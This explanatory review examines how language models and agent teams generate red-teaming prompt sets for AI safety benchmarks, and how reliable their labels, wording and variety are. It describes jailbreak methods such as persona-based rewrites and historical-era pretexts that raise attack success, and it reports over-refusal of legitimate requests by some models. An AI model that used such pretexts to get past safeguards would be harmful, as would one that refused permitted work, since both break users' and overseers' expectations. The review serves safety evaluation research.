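# Persona-driven, multi-agent generation of red-teaming prompts, and how far light human review can be trusted

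## What red-teaming prompt sets are and why machines now write them

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) traces the name to American military exercises in which some of a force's own members played the enemy. To red-team a language model, a tester usually writes a red-teaming prompt, which is a message that might draw out something unsafe, then sends it and reads the response. Safety benchmarks standardize this process by having users run one fixed collection of prompts, called a prompt set, on many models and compare the results.

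At first, people wrote these prompts. Language models now produce them by the tens of thousands. The models are often told to write as a particular kind of person, and often few or no people read the results.

### The parts of a benchmark and its two scores

A benchmark starts from a hazard taxonomy, a list of the harm categories that the prompt set must cover, such as fraud or self-harm. Its developers write or collect prompts for each category and send them to the model under test, called the target model. A judge model, usually another language model with written rules, then labels each response as safe or unsafe. The score is the share of responses labeled safe, or the share labeled unsafe.

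The attack success rate is the share of harmful prompts that get an unsafe response from the target model. If a prompt set contains 200 harmful prompts and the judge model labels 30 of the responses unsafe, the attack success rate is 30/200, or 15%.

A model that refused every message would have an attack success rate of zero and no use. Testers therefore send harmless prompts as well and count the refusals. If the target model refuses 12 of 100 harmless prompts, its over-refusal rate is 12%. The informative prompts here look alarming and are not, such as the question of how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), an example from *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026). *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) gives the rate as a formula:

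$$ORR(M) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} D(M(x))$$

Here X is the set of harmless prompts, M(x) is the model's response to prompt x, and D equals 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. In that paper, D compares the opening of a response with stock refusal phrases, so a response that opens with a refusal and then helps still counts as a refusal.

Testers need both rates because a model can improve on one and get worse on the other. In one set of cybersecurity tests, Anthropic found that its Claude Sonnet 5 model refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

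These fractions depend on choices that a reader of the final number rarely sees, such as the number of tries at each prompt. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a published comparison in which one attack method had 392 tries at each prompt and the other had one. A prompt with a 1% chance of success on a single try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392, so the two success rates were not comparable.

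The judge model is another such choice. If α is the true rate of unsafe responses, the expected measured rate is the judge's detection rate times α, plus its false-alarm rate times (1 − α). Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two target models both have a true rate of 50% and the judge classifies 80% of each model's responses correctly. The measured rates are 46% and 60% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two models.

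Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, measured how large such effects are. They separated the prompts of five benchmarks from their scoring methods and ran every combination on 13 models. ForbiddenQuestions had an unsafe rate of 97% under its own scoring method, but about 12% when the same responses were scored with JailbreakBench's method. Changing the scoring method affected the results more than changing the prompts did, though they treat that comparison as suggestive because it covers only 13 models.

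### AILuminate v1.0

Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, describe a benchmark that has all of these parts at industrial scale. The non-profit MLCommons developed it with the AI Verify Foundation. Its taxonomy has twelve hazard categories:

- Physical hazards: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons.
- Nonphysical hazards: intellectual property, defamation, nonviolent crimes, hate, and privacy.
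- Contextual hazards, which matter in some applications and not in others: sexual content and specialised advice (medical, legal, financial or electoral).

A written standard for each category separates acceptable from unacceptable responses. For instance, a response may describe violent crime but may not enable, encourage or endorse it.

The prompt set has 24,000 English prompts, split evenly between a practice set for developers and the official test, which MLCommons keeps secret so that nobody can tune a model to it. Each half has 1,000 prompts per category. MLCommons bought the prompts from three suppliers. The suppliers could derive some of them from a seed prompt (an existing prompt used to make new ones) and had to declare any that a language model had helped to write or translate. MLCommons then ran its own quality checks.

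The suppliers wrote prompts for two personas, which are descriptions of the person asking. The "naive" user is malicious or vulnerable and asks for hazardous material directly. The "knowledgeable" user has the same aims but a basic understanding of AI safety, and may give a misleading context for the request. Neither is an expert attacker. Ghosh and colleagues warn that an expert who adapted to a specific model would get a substantially higher rate of unsafe responses, so a good grade is evidence only about ordinary misuse.

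A model's grade depends on how its share of violating responses compares with a reference score, which is the worse score of the two best small open models. If the reference is 2%, a model at 0.8% earns "Very Good" and a model at 7% earns "Poor". "Excellent" has a fixed threshold of 0.1%, which is twelve violating responses on an official set of 12,000 prompts, so the quality of individual prompts matters a good deal.

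### From hand-written attacks to recipes

Anthropic ran a large red-teaming effort using the older, manual method. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, paid 324 American crowdworkers to try to make an AI assistant behave badly in conversation. They collected 38,961 attempts, but about 80% came from roughly 50 people, so even a large hand-written set can reflect the habits of a few dozen people. Of the 115 workers who answered a demographic survey, none was under 25.

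Some months earlier, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had used a language model to write the prompts in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. One model generated questions, the target model answered them, and a classifier picked out the offensive answers. The question-writing model produced half a million distinct questions from a one-line instruction to list questions for someone, and 3.7% of them drew offensive replies from a large chatbot. The researchers then trained the question-writing model with rewards for provoking such replies. The best-scoring version succeeded more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", because training had converged on variations of asking what someone would do if they were invisible.

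*AART* (AI-assisted red-teaming), by Radharapu, Robinson and colleagues at Google (2023), limits people to guiding how a model generates the prompts. Application developers choose dimensions such as type of harm, text format and region of the world, and a model writes a long list of entries for each. The developers prune the lists and decide how many prompts each entry should get. A model then combines entries into prompts and records which entries it used, so the developers can check coverage without labelling every prompt by hand.

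The recipe yielded 3,269 prompts in a demonstration where nobody pruned the lists. Radharapu and colleagues read 120 of them and judged 92.5% to be good quality. By a keyword count, 41% of the prompts named a region, compared with under 2% of the prompts from Anthropic's crowdworkers, who hadn't been asked to include regions. The spread was still uneven, with five regions making up more than half of all the mentions.

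Teams of agents have since replaced these systems. Each agent is a language model that handles one task in the process. *SafetyFlow* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes one such team, and *Automated Safety Benchmarking* (2026) describes another that builds tests for image-reading models.

### Why developers automate

The most obvious reasons to have machines write the prompts are cost and speed. Perez and colleagues argued that the expense of human writing limits both the number and the diversity of test cases. Zhu and colleagues report that SafetyFlow's benchmark of more than 20,000 prompts took four days to build, while earlier benchmarks typically took over a month. That comparison somewhat overstates the time saved, because nearly half of SafetyFlow's raw material came from existing datasets, and the four days don't include the work of creating them.

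The work can also hurt the people who do it. A red-teamer has to think like an abuser or an extremist, write and document the material, then start again. Pendse and colleagues cite accounts of moral injury, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and symptoms of post-traumatic stress among red-teamers, and argue that acting out harm does damage that merely viewing it may not. By contrast, Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic found that their crowdworkers enjoyed the task and had no significant negative emotions. However, those workers chose topics within their own tolerance, and designers of a benchmark that must fill every hazard category cannot leave the choice of topic to its writers.

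Covering more languages is harder, because few organisations can hire enough writers who know both a language and the local forms of harm. MLCommons acknowledged that its main suppliers relied on machine translation and a lay understanding of Hindi-speaking Indian culture. It commissioned an Indian group, Tattle Civic Tech, to write 1,000 Hindi prompts in each of two categories with the help of social workers, journalists and psychologists. Such work is slow, even for two categories in one language, which makes automation attractive. But automation is also at its weakest here. MLCommons reports that for many African languages, neither language models nor automatic evaluators offer the coverage that the benchmark needs.

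Finally, benchmarks become less useful over time. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), a study of benchmark developers, points to leakage, where test items end up in training data, and saturation, where nearly every model does well and the test no longer distinguishes between them. AILuminate's managers hold reserve prompts to rotate into the official set. A benchmark that needs new prompts at regular intervals creates recurring writing work, which may be the most durable argument for using machines.

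### What a sound prompt requires

None of these reasons bears on whether the prompts are good. What must be true of a generated prompt for its score to be meaningful?

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) draws on measurement theory to distinguish content validity (whether the tasks cover the relevant domain) from ecological validity (whether scores support claims about behaviour in deployment). It adds that a benchmark can return the same score every time and still cover too little of what it is meant to measure. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) calls the typical score a "proxy-of-a-proxy" because prompts stand in for safety and numbers then stand in for the responses. For prompts to represent safety well, each needs a correct label, natural wording and relevance to its hazard, and the set needs variety.

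A label is correct if it matches whether the prompt is actually harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues inspected a published set of 160 prompts labelled harmful. Of the ten on political activities, they found one that a model could not fulfil without clearly violating the relevant policy, seven that were borderline and two that were plainly fine. The adult content category included questions about how subscription websites charge their customers. High attack success rates in such categories mostly show that models answer ordinary questions.

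Mislabeled prompts can make the measured rate of unsafe responses too high or too low. Suppose 100 of 1,000 "harmful" prompts are actually harmless, and the target model answers all of those while responding unsafely to 5% of the other 900. If the judge counts any answer as a successful attack, the measured rate is 14.5% (145 of 1,000). If it counts only answers with unsafe content, the rate is 4.5% (45 of 1,000). The true rate is 5% (45 of the 900 harmful prompts). In an over-refusal test, a model loses marks for rightly refusing a harmful prompt that was mislabeled as harmless. Some prompts also have no settled label. *Between Rigor and Reality* cites a review of 210 safety benchmarks in which 94% disclosed uncertainty about the labels of their items.

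A prompt is naturally worded if a real person might plausibly type it. Perez and colleagues asked for well-formed language because test cases should represent failures users may actually meet. Wording also affects scoring. In Khan and Hadfield-Menell's experiment, the scoring methods disagreed most over responses to prompts from HarmEval, a benchmark whose developers had kept only prompts that a toxicity filter rated as highly toxic. The average standard deviation in the unsafe rate was 0.197 for HarmEval, against 0.107 for StrongREJECT, whose developers had selected prompts with specific, checkable answers. Crude language apparently makes a prompt look like a strong test without making the response easier to judge. Even AILuminate's prompts are engineered imitations, because privacy rules and the nature of the material make it almost impossible to use recordings of real users.

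A prompt is relevant if it tests the hazard it is filed under. AILuminate's category grades assume that an unsafe response belongs to the same category as its prompt, so a misfiled prompt under "privacy" distorts the privacy grade. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that different benchmarks ranked models similarly on fraud (average rank correlation 0.84) but not on privacy (0.29), which suggests that "privacy" covers different things in different prompt sets. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of the benchmark HarmBench, found that no single underlying trait accounted for the pattern of responses, so HarmBench's total score does not isolate a tendency to refuse harmful requests.

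A set's defect rate is the share of its prompts that fail on such grounds. On AILuminate's official test, a 1% defect rate would mean 120 unsound prompts, ten times the number of violating responses that the top grade allows.

The "invisible" questions failed the variety requirement. Each might pass as a fair test on its own, but a thousand of them carry little more information than a few. Less obvious repetition is also common. Zhu and colleagues searched four existing benchmarks for near-duplicates and found that about 30% of the prompts in each were redundant, and 40% in one. A reviewer can judge label, wording and relevance by reading one prompt at a time, but judging variety requires looking at the set as a whole. Under light review, where people read a small sample or nothing at all, a reviewer could approve fifty prompts out of 12,000, be right about every one, and not notice that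 a whole kind of user is missing.

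## How personas shape the prompts

A generator can add missing kinds of user to a prompt set by telling the model whom to write as. AILuminate's suppliers had two personas, which differed mainly in how much the user knew about AI safety. Newer systems use hundreds or even hundreds of thousands of personas, described in much more detail. PersonaTeaming, from Carnegie Mellon University and Apple, applies detailed personas to red teaming. Deng, Kim and colleagues introduced the method in *Persona Teaming* (2025). In *PersonaTeaming* (2026), Deng, Jha and colleagues tested it on more target models and gave it to working red-teamers.

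### What a persona adds to a list of hazards and styles

PersonaTeaming builds on RainbowPlus, an automated method by Quy-Anh Dang and colleagues. RainbowPlus has a language model rewrite seed prompts, each time for a chosen risk category (such as discrimination) and attack style (such as misspelling). The developers set both lists before the run, so they know every possible combination in advance.

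Deng and colleagues call a persona a "latent" specification, meaning that most of what it contributes isn't written down. When a developer describes a 34-year-old mother of two in Austin, the rewriting model infers the tone, motive, pretext, vocabulary and situation from that description. In one test, this persona led GPT-4o to write a first-person question about keeping a gun at home, with her family's safety as the reason. Her description doesn't mention guns or fear of crime, so the model added the worry about safety and used it as the pretext.

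Developers can therefore get combinations that nobody thought to list, but they lose some control over coverage. With a recipe like AART's, they can count how many prompts used each entry. A motive the model made up appears only in the finished prompt, so somebody has to read or classify the prompts to find out which motives the set contains.

### Expert attackers and ordinary users

PersonaTeaming has two types of persona, and they have different fields.

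| | Expert red-teamer | Ordinary user |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, age, occupation, location | Name, age, sex, ethnicity, race, Hispanic origin, city, state, occupation |
| Beliefs and means | No set fields | Political views, party, religion, total wealth |
| Background | Professional history | Personal life, leaving out professional expertise |
| Behaviour | Skills and traits useful for an attack | Everyday circumstances, vulnerabilities, habits of using AI |
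| Hand-written examples | Political strategist, historical revisionist | Stay-at-home mother, yoga instructor |

In these examples, the strategist is an expert in persuasion and manipulation, and the revisionist is an expert in building arguments from selective evidence. Neither specializes in breaking language models. Both descriptions also state a motive, such as a desire to shape policy. The ordinary users have no reason to want anything harmful, so the model has to supply one.

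Deng and colleagues found that language models tended to produce attacker-like personas even when asked for ordinary people, so their instructions repeat the word "everyday". They also gave the model personas they had written themselves as examples, and warn that these may influence its output. The examples also have flaws. One is a 35-year-old strategist with "over two decades" of campaign experience, who would have had to start at 15 or younger.

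### PersonaTeaming step by step

The process begins with a seed prompt, which in the published tests came from HarmBench. The developer either supplies a fixed persona or chooses a type and lets an algorithm find one. The algorithm has three steps:

1. GPT-4o writes a new persona to suit the seed prompt.
2. GPT-4o scores the current persona and the new one for their fit with the seed prompt, from 0 (unsuitable) to 1 (perfectly suitable). It considers each persona's background, its traits, how well its skills match the prompt and whether it offers an unusual angle.
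3. The algorithm keeps the persona with the higher score. If the scores are equal, it keeps the new one.

In symbols, let p be the current persona, p′ the new one, x the seed prompt and s the fit score. The algorithm then keeps

$$ p_{\text{next}} = \begin{cases} p' & \text{if } s(p', x) \geq s(p, x) \\ p & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} $$

GPT-4o then rewrites the seed prompt as the chosen persona might put it. The target model answers, and a judge model labels the answer safe or unsafe.

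Here is a harmless run with invented scores, starting from the yoga instructor:

| Seed prompt | Current persona | New persona | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do I stop a neighbour's dog barking? | Yoga instructor, 0.4 | Night-shift nurse, 0.8 | Nurse |
| What is a cheap dinner for four? | Night-shift nurse, 0.6 | Father on a tight budget, 0.6 | Father (tie) |
| How do I get a landlord to fix a boiler? | Father on a tight budget, 0.7 | First-year student, 0.5 | Father |

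With the nurse as the persona, the first seed prompt might become "I work nights and next door's dog barks from nine till two, how do I bring it up without starting a row?" The shift work and the wish to avoid a quarrel were not in the seed prompt. Deng and colleagues report that letting a new persona win ties stops the process from settling on a single high-scoring persona over a long run.

Two instructions limit what the personas can do. Under the scoring instruction, all personas, including ordinary users, are judged on whether they would be effective at producing harmful variations. A persona can therefore score highest because it makes a good attacker, even if such a person would be unlikely to send the message. The rewriting instruction requires a single line with no special characters, so the prompts can't reproduce much of how people actually type, such as line breaks and emoji.

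### The diversity score

Both papers measure variety with a diversity score, which is 1 minus Self-BLEU. BLEU is a measure of word overlap that researchers developed for grading machine translation, and Self-BLEU applies it within a set by comparing the prompts with one another. Deng and colleagues count single words. If we leave out BLEU's adjustment for length, the score for n prompts is roughly

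$$ \text{Diversity} = 1 - \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} o_{ij} $$

where o is the share of the words in prompt i that also occur in prompt j. A score near 0 means that the prompts use almost the same words, and a score of 1 means that they have none in common.

Word overlap is a poor guide to meaning. "How do I reset my router" and "How do I reset my password" share five of their six words, so they score only 0.17, although they ask for different things. "What returns a wifi box to factory settings" shares no words with the router question, so that pair scores 1, although both ask for the same thing. The score also can't show whether a set covers many hazards or many kinds of people.

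Deng and colleagues added two measures based on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. One measure compares each successful prompt with the most similar unsuccessful one. The other looks at how each successful rewrite changed its seed prompt. With e(p) as the embedding of the rewrite and e(s) as that of its seed, it is

$$ D = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left\lVert \left(e(p_i) - e(s_i)\right) - \left(e(p_j) - e(s_j)\right) \right\rVert $$

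If every rewrite were identical, the p terms in this formula would cancel and D would equal the average distance between the seed prompts, not zero. A high D therefore doesn't rule out repetition.

### What the evaluations found

In 2025, Deng and colleagues used GPT-4o as the rewriter, the target model and the judge. Each condition ran for 200 rounds of ten rewrites, giving 2,000 prompts. RainbowPlus alone had an attack success rate of 11%. Adding the historical revisionist persona raised it to 28%, a relative gain of 144.1% (calculated from unrounded rates) and the largest in the study. Each of the two hand-written ordinary-user personas reached 13%. That two-point gap would be at the edge of what chance could produce even if the prompts were independent, and they are not independent because they are rewrites of at most 150 seed prompts.

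The revisionist persona may have helped mainly because it applied one effective attack style to every prompt. Deng and colleagues suggest that it worked well because it moved requests into past eras, and RainbowPlus already has an attack style that does this. Neither paper includes the obvious control of using that style for every prompt without a persona.

In 2026, Deng and colleagues ran nine conditions on six target models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, two sizes of Qwen2.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They again used up to 150 seed prompts from HarmBench. The GPT-4o results repeat the 2025 figures, so the new evidence comes from the other five models. The averages over all six were:

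| Condition | Attack success rate | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|
| RainbowPlus alone | 15.3% | 0.592 |
| RainbowPlus + political strategist | 21.0% | 0.553 |
| RainbowPlus + historical revisionist | 25.7% | 0.580 |
| RainbowPlus + stay-at-home mother | 14.3% | 0.565 |
| RainbowPlus + yoga instructor | 13.3% | 0.633 |
| RainbowPlus + generated experts | 22.3% | 0.632 |
| RainbowPlus + generated ordinary users | 16.0% | 0.670 |
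| Generated experts only | 19.0% | 0.510 |
| Generated ordinary users only | 14.2% | 0.535 |

Expert personas raised the average attack success rate in every condition, but the gains varied a lot by target model. The revisionist added 17 percentage points on GPT-4o but only three on each Gemini model. Generated experts made no difference on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Personas of ordinary users did not help in the same way. On average, both hand-written ones did worse than RainbowPlus alone, and generated ones improved on it by less than a point. The hand-written personas beat this baseline only on larger models. Both did so on GPT-4o, and the mother persona did on Qwen2.5-72B. On all three smaller models, they matched the baseline or fell below it. These results don't fit Deng and colleagues' suggestion that ordinary-user personas work on smaller models but struggle against more robust ones.

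The case for ordinary-user personas is stronger on variety. When these personas were generated and combined with RainbowPlus, the prompts had the highest diversity score of any condition. But the mother's prompts were less diverse than the baseline, probably because a fixed persona repeats the same details. Her influence on wording also seems limited. Of the ten terms that most set her successful prompts apart, "homemade" and "mom discreetly" clearly reflect her, while six refer to past decades.

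Personas also worked less well without RainbowPlus's categories and styles. On Qwen2.5-72B, generated personas of ordinary users had an attack success rate of 21% on their own, about twice the baseline, but a diversity score of only 0.10. Their prompts converged on wording close to the seed prompts. Judged by attack success rate alone, this would look like one of the better results.

Deng and colleagues tentatively conclude that demographic details make prompts more varied, while stated motives make attacks succeed. The average results fit this conclusion, but the two types of persona differ in many fields at once, and the study has only two hand-written examples of each. Testing the idea would require giving the yoga instructor persona a motive and changing nothing else.

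All of these success rates also depend on GPT-4o, which both rewrote the prompts and judged the answers. If it fails to recognise some kind of harm, it may neither write prompts that test for it nor count the failures. Its errors could differ between conditions, as a judge's errors did between the two target models in Chouldechova and colleagues' example, so some of the smaller gaps in the table may come from the judge. In 2025, Deng and colleagues acknowledged that the judge might do poorly on subjective matters such as bias against marginalised groups. They proposed human labelling as a next step, but the 2026 evaluation again relied on GPT-4o's labels.

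If ordinary people rarely get unsafe answers, a good benchmark of everyday misuse should have a low attack success rate. It matters more that the prompts resemble what these people would write, but neither evaluation measured this.

### Practitioners who wrote their own personas

Deng and colleagues also built an interface in which people write personas, have a model use them to rewrite seed prompts, and then edit the results themselves. Eleven industry practitioners tried it. They spent about ten minutes rewriting prompts by hand, ten using fixed risk categories and attack styles, and thirty working with personas.

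Ten of the eleven participants wrote a persona based on themselves. These personas tended to cover hobbies, upbringing and work, much like the ordinary-user type. When participants invented someone else, they wrote about skills and expertise and were more willing to push towards harmful material. One said that writing "I" felt too close. Writing as someone else may protect the writer, but Deng and colleagues note that it may also move the prompts further from real experience.

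All the participants were surprised by the prompts the system made from their own personas, and found them more organic than those from fixed categories. However, they saw the tool's output as a starting point, and broadly agreed that it should not replace human red-teamers or produce finished, realistic test data.

Participants' edits seemed to matter more than how many personas they wrote. The number of edits to persona-based prompts correlated positively with successful attacks (r = 0.79), while the number of personas correlated negatively (r = −0.68). One participant wrote four personas, made nine edits and succeeded four times. The participant who wrote the most personas made three edits and had no successes, although the paper elsewhere reports one success for the same person.

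Eleven participants are too few for firm conclusions, and Deng and colleagues treat the correlations as hypotheses. Time spent writing personas also left less time for editing. Everyone used the three methods in the same order, so practice may account for some of the apparent benefit of personas. Still, if much of the benefit comes from human editing, we can infer little from this study about persona prompts that nobody edits.

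### Finding people whom an average leaves out

Other generators also rely on personas. *AutoRed* (Diao, Mou and colleagues, 2025) uses no seed prompts and has a model write harmful requests directly from persona descriptions. In IBM's PCAP, a model writes attacks from the standpoint of assigned personas. Agent teams use simpler versions, such as SafetyFlow's random roles and the generational personas of SEA-Guard, a safety project for Southeast Asia. In all of them, the supply of personas determines which kinds of people can appear in the prompts.

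Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026) found in *Persona Generators* that asking a model for a diverse group of people tends to produce stereotypical and agreeable characters. In one simulated car crash, personas from standard methods stayed polite and cooperative even though a distracted driver had badly damaged their car.

Most persona sets aim to match a population, so a view held by 1% of people appears in about 1% of personas. Paglieri and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that this goal is also wrong for stress tests. They propose "support coverage", which means including the full range of views, however rare. A few unusual users can cause the most serious failures, and a set that matches the population may contain too few of them for anyone to notice.

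Their method searches for a program that writes personas, instead of improving the personas one by one:

1. A language model writes a questionnaire on some topic, with two or three dimensions along which people might differ.
2. The program places 25 people at different points on those dimensions and then fills in their descriptions.
3. A model answers the questionnaire as each person, and six measures show how widely the answers spread.
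4. AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model edits code and the best-scoring versions survive, revises the program. It does this for 500 rounds.

On ten questionnaires not used in the search, the best program covered 82% of the possible range of answers, against 73% for the next-best method. Paglieri and colleagues then compared 100 of its personas with 1,000 real people who had taken a standard personality test. The personas covered 62.9% of the range of human answers, and 98% of the personas fell within that range. Personas based on US demographic statistics covered 51.5%. A held-out group of real people covered about 91%, so the program's personas still missed a large part of human variety.

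The more varied personas also raised practical problems in a simulated test of a meal-delivery app, such as limited fridge space in shared flats and older customers who needed to order by landline. The personas based on US statistics did much worse when the task was a move to London. Paglieri and colleagues did not test red-teaming prompts, but a similar gap could matter there.

Covering rare kinds of users makes a test set's overall score harder to interpret. Suppose that 1% of users ask questions in a way that draws unsafe answers 20% of the time, while the rate for everyone else is 1%. The true overall rate is about 1.2%. If half the prompts in a test set come from the rare group, the measured rate is 10.5%. The set helps developers find the problem, but they would need to reweight the results to estimate how often users will meet it.

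### Changing the voice and keeping the request

PersonaTeaming changes both what a prompt asks for and how it sounds. *PersonaFactory* (Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag, November 2026) rewrites the user's side of existing conversations to make training data, and is meant to change only the user's voice.

Each of its 743,010 personas has two layers. The background layer includes age, gender, region, occupation, education, native language, hobbies and attitude to AI. The style layer covers capitalization, punctuation, emoji, abbreviations, typos, message structure and sign-offs, along with a few personal quirks and a sample message.

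The style layer makes a large difference. Doan and colleagues rewrote the same 800 prompts with several kinds of persona description, and a judge model checked whether each result matched the persona's style. With a 13-word description that said nothing about writing style, 5.5% of results matched, barely more than the 3.1% with no persona. An 83-word description reached 43.5%, and the full PersonaFactory format reached 69.2%. A short biography may therefore change what a model writes about but leave the personas sounding much the same.

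To protect the request, the system hides code, web addresses, numbers and quoted text before rewriting and restores them afterwards. It discards a rewrite that is less than half the length of the original. A judge model then compares the two versions. Across about 2.4 million user messages, it found that:

- 74.0% made the same request
- 18.5% added something
- 4.1% dropped something
- 3.5% changed the scope.

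The main request survived in 97.2% of messages. Doan and colleagues used a strict check and a looser one, which measure different things. The looser check passed 91.5% of the messages that the strict one had flagged. Two of the researchers also labelled 100 messages by hand and agreed that the main request survived in 92.

The additions often come from the persona's life. In one case, a request for examples of situations that call for quick decisions became a request about asylum cases when the persona was an asylum policy adviser. The rewriting model also affects how often content is added. One model added content to 8.9% of messages even without a persona.

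An extra detail does little harm in training data but can ruin a safety test. For example, a question about opening a locked car takes on a different meaning if the rewriter adds that the car belongs to an ex-partner. If rewriting changed red-teaming prompts as often as it changed the messages Doan and colleagues studied, about 260 in every 1,000 would need a second look before anyone could rely on the original label. The real figure could be higher or lower, since those messages came from ordinary conversations.

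### The objection that personas produce stereotypes

A model that has to infer how a person talks and what they want from their race, religion and income may fall back on stereotypes. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that some of their generated personas were "fairly stereotypical". One practitioner in their study said that most of the prompts sounded like an outsider describing a group, not a member of it speaking. Deng and colleagues also see a risk that developers will treat marginalised identities as convenient tools for an attack. They may have added to the problem by asking for "vulnerable populations" and personal vulnerabilities, alongside race and religion, in their instructions for generating ordinary users.

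They reply that identity is a condition of the test, not the threat itself. The test is meant to check whether a model stays equally safe and helpful when the same request comes from a rural retiree, a non-native speaker or a stay-at-home parent. They recommend reporting the personas that failed to draw unsafe answers as well as those that succeeded. They also advise developers to describe people's circumstances rather than assumed group traits, to involve people from the communities concerned when the stakes are high, and to review the full set of personas for skewed portrayals and missing groups.

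Doan and colleagues tried to reduce stereotypes in their personas. In early versions, Swiss personas were mostly watchmakers or software engineers, so the researchers began choosing occupations independently of region. They also told the model to avoid any quirk that would plausibly apply to most people of the same region, gender or education. A judge model flagged only 0.2% of the personas for more than trivial stereotyping. This low rate is encouraging, but a judge model can miss stereotypes that it shares with the model that generated the personas. Choosing occupations independently of region also removes real regional differences.

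Deng and colleagues' defence depends on comparing the same request across different people, but their evaluation doesn't do that. When PersonaTeaming gives a seed prompt to the strategist and then to the mother, it produces two different requests. If the target model answers one and refuses the other, the cause could be the identity, the new motive or the changed content. A fair comparison would keep the request fixed and vary only the voice, as PersonaFactory tries to do, and would exclude any pair whose meaning had changed.

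## How the agents divide the work

Besides writing in a persona's voice, a generator has to choose the hazards, fill the gaps, remove repetition and check the labels. SafetyFlow and SEA-Guard pass this work from one agent to the next, while LPS-Bench puts a coordinating agent in charge and has experts read every draft.

### SafetyFlow's seven agents

SafetyFlow starts with about two million harmful texts. Of these, 47.6% come from existing datasets, 30.9% from language models, and 21.5% from websites such as Reddit. Seven agents reduce this pool to 23,446 prompts in 94 hours. All seven run on the model DeepSeek-V3 and work by writing and running Python code.

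| Agent | What goes in | What it does | What comes out | Hours | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ingestion | Raw texts | Extracts plain text; drops short sentences and all but eight languages | Texts in one format | 0.05 | 100% |
| Categorisation | Clean texts, three existing taxonomies | Merges the taxonomies and files each text | Texts sorted by hazard | 5.4 | 90% |
| Generation | Sorted texts | Writes more for thin categories | A more even pool | 33.6 | 100% |
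| Augmentation | The evened pool | Rephrases and translates each text | A larger, more varied pool | 20.7 | 90% |
| Deduplication | The enlarged pool | Deletes near-duplicates | A smaller pool | 4.9 | 80% |
| Filtration | The smaller pool | Tries each prompt on several models and drops the ineffective ones | The finished prompt set | 24.6 | 70% |
| Dynamic evaluation | The finished prompt set | Alters prompts at test time | Harder versions of the same prompts | 4.7 | 80% |

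For the categorisation step, Zhu and colleagues first asked models for a complete list of hazards. The lists varied between attempts and left gaps, so the agent now merges the taxonomies of three published benchmarks. The result has 7 broad dimensions, 51 categories and 265 subcategories. It is more consistent than the model-generated lists, but it will probably lack any hazard that all three benchmarks missed. Some categories also overlap. For example, defamation appears under both human rights, where it concerns individuals, and malicious use, where it usually concerns companies.

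The generation agent uses a model without the usual safety training to write texts for categories that have few. The augmentation agent then rephrases each text in a random role, such as teacher or gambler, and a random tone, such as angry or cheerful. These roles are much less detailed than the personas in PersonaTeaming and, given Doan and colleagues' results with short descriptions, may add little beyond the tone.

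The same agent translates every prompt into English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French, German, Russian and Arabic. The next step, deduplication, deletes any text whose embedding is too similar to another's. An embedding model that works across languages places a sentence and its translation close together, so this step may delete many of the translations. Zhu and colleagues' breakdown of the finished set by hazard doesn't show how many remain.

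The filtration agent removes harmless prompts and any that fail to draw an unsafe answer from a random group of models, so the set depends on that group's weaknesses. The dynamic evaluation agent works only during testing, when it rewords prompts, adds context or applies known attack methods. A setting controls how strongly it alters the prompts. Developers can therefore make an ageing benchmark harder without writing new prompts.

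### Decisions that people made in advance

People made many of the important choices in SafetyFlow before its four-day run began. They picked the sources, wrote nine tools and required the agents to use them. Zhu and colleagues describe the system as working without any human intervention, but that applies only to the run itself.

When the deduplication agent chose its own similarity threshold, it typically picked 0.9, which kept many redundant texts, so the researchers fixed it at 0.75. If two prompts have a similarity of 0.8, the lower threshold deletes one of them, while 0.9 would have kept both. Such a pair might be a trivial rewording, or it might be the same question from two quite different people, so the threshold affects how much of the variety from roles and tones reaches the final set.

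People also overruled the agents on methods. The deduplication agent tended to choose older embedding models and had trouble using one released in June 2025, so the researchers wrote a tool for the newer model. Agents generally recommended a further search for sentences with similar structure, but the researchers dropped it because it would have taken too long on a pool of this size.

### What SafetyFlow's tests measured

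In ten trials, the full pipeline succeeded 60% of the time. If the agents failed independently, multiplying their success rates would give only 36%, so failures probably clustered in the same runs. Zhu and colleagues count code bugs and runs of more than three days as failures, so the success rate measures whether the code finished and doesn't measure the quality of the prompts. Someone also has to notice and deal with the 40% of runs that fail.

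The comparison of agent engines (the language models that drive the agents) has the same limit. Zhu and colleagues tried seven engines on the two least reliable construction steps. Success ranged from 70% to 90% for deduplication and from 60% to 70% for filtration. If each figure again comes from ten trials, many of the differences between engines amount to a single run. The results suggest that several models can operate the tools, but do not show whether they would produce equally good prompts.

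Zhu and colleagues also removed agents and measured the number of prompts left and the gap in safety scores between the safest and least safe target models.

| Agent removed | Prompts | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23,446 | 33.4 |
| Generation | 19,885 | 31.1 |
| Augmentation | 21,368 | 32.0 |
| Generation and augmentation | 18,336 | 30.3 |
| Deduplication | 46,534 | 27.6 |
| Filtration | 69,436 | 12.7 |
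| Dynamic evaluation | 23,446 | 30.7 |

The roles, tones and translations together account for about 2,000 prompts and 1.4 points of the gap. Filtration contributes far more to the gap, as expected, because it keeps only prompts that at least one model has failed. A wide gap makes models easier to rank, but mislabelled or unnatural prompts could also widen it.

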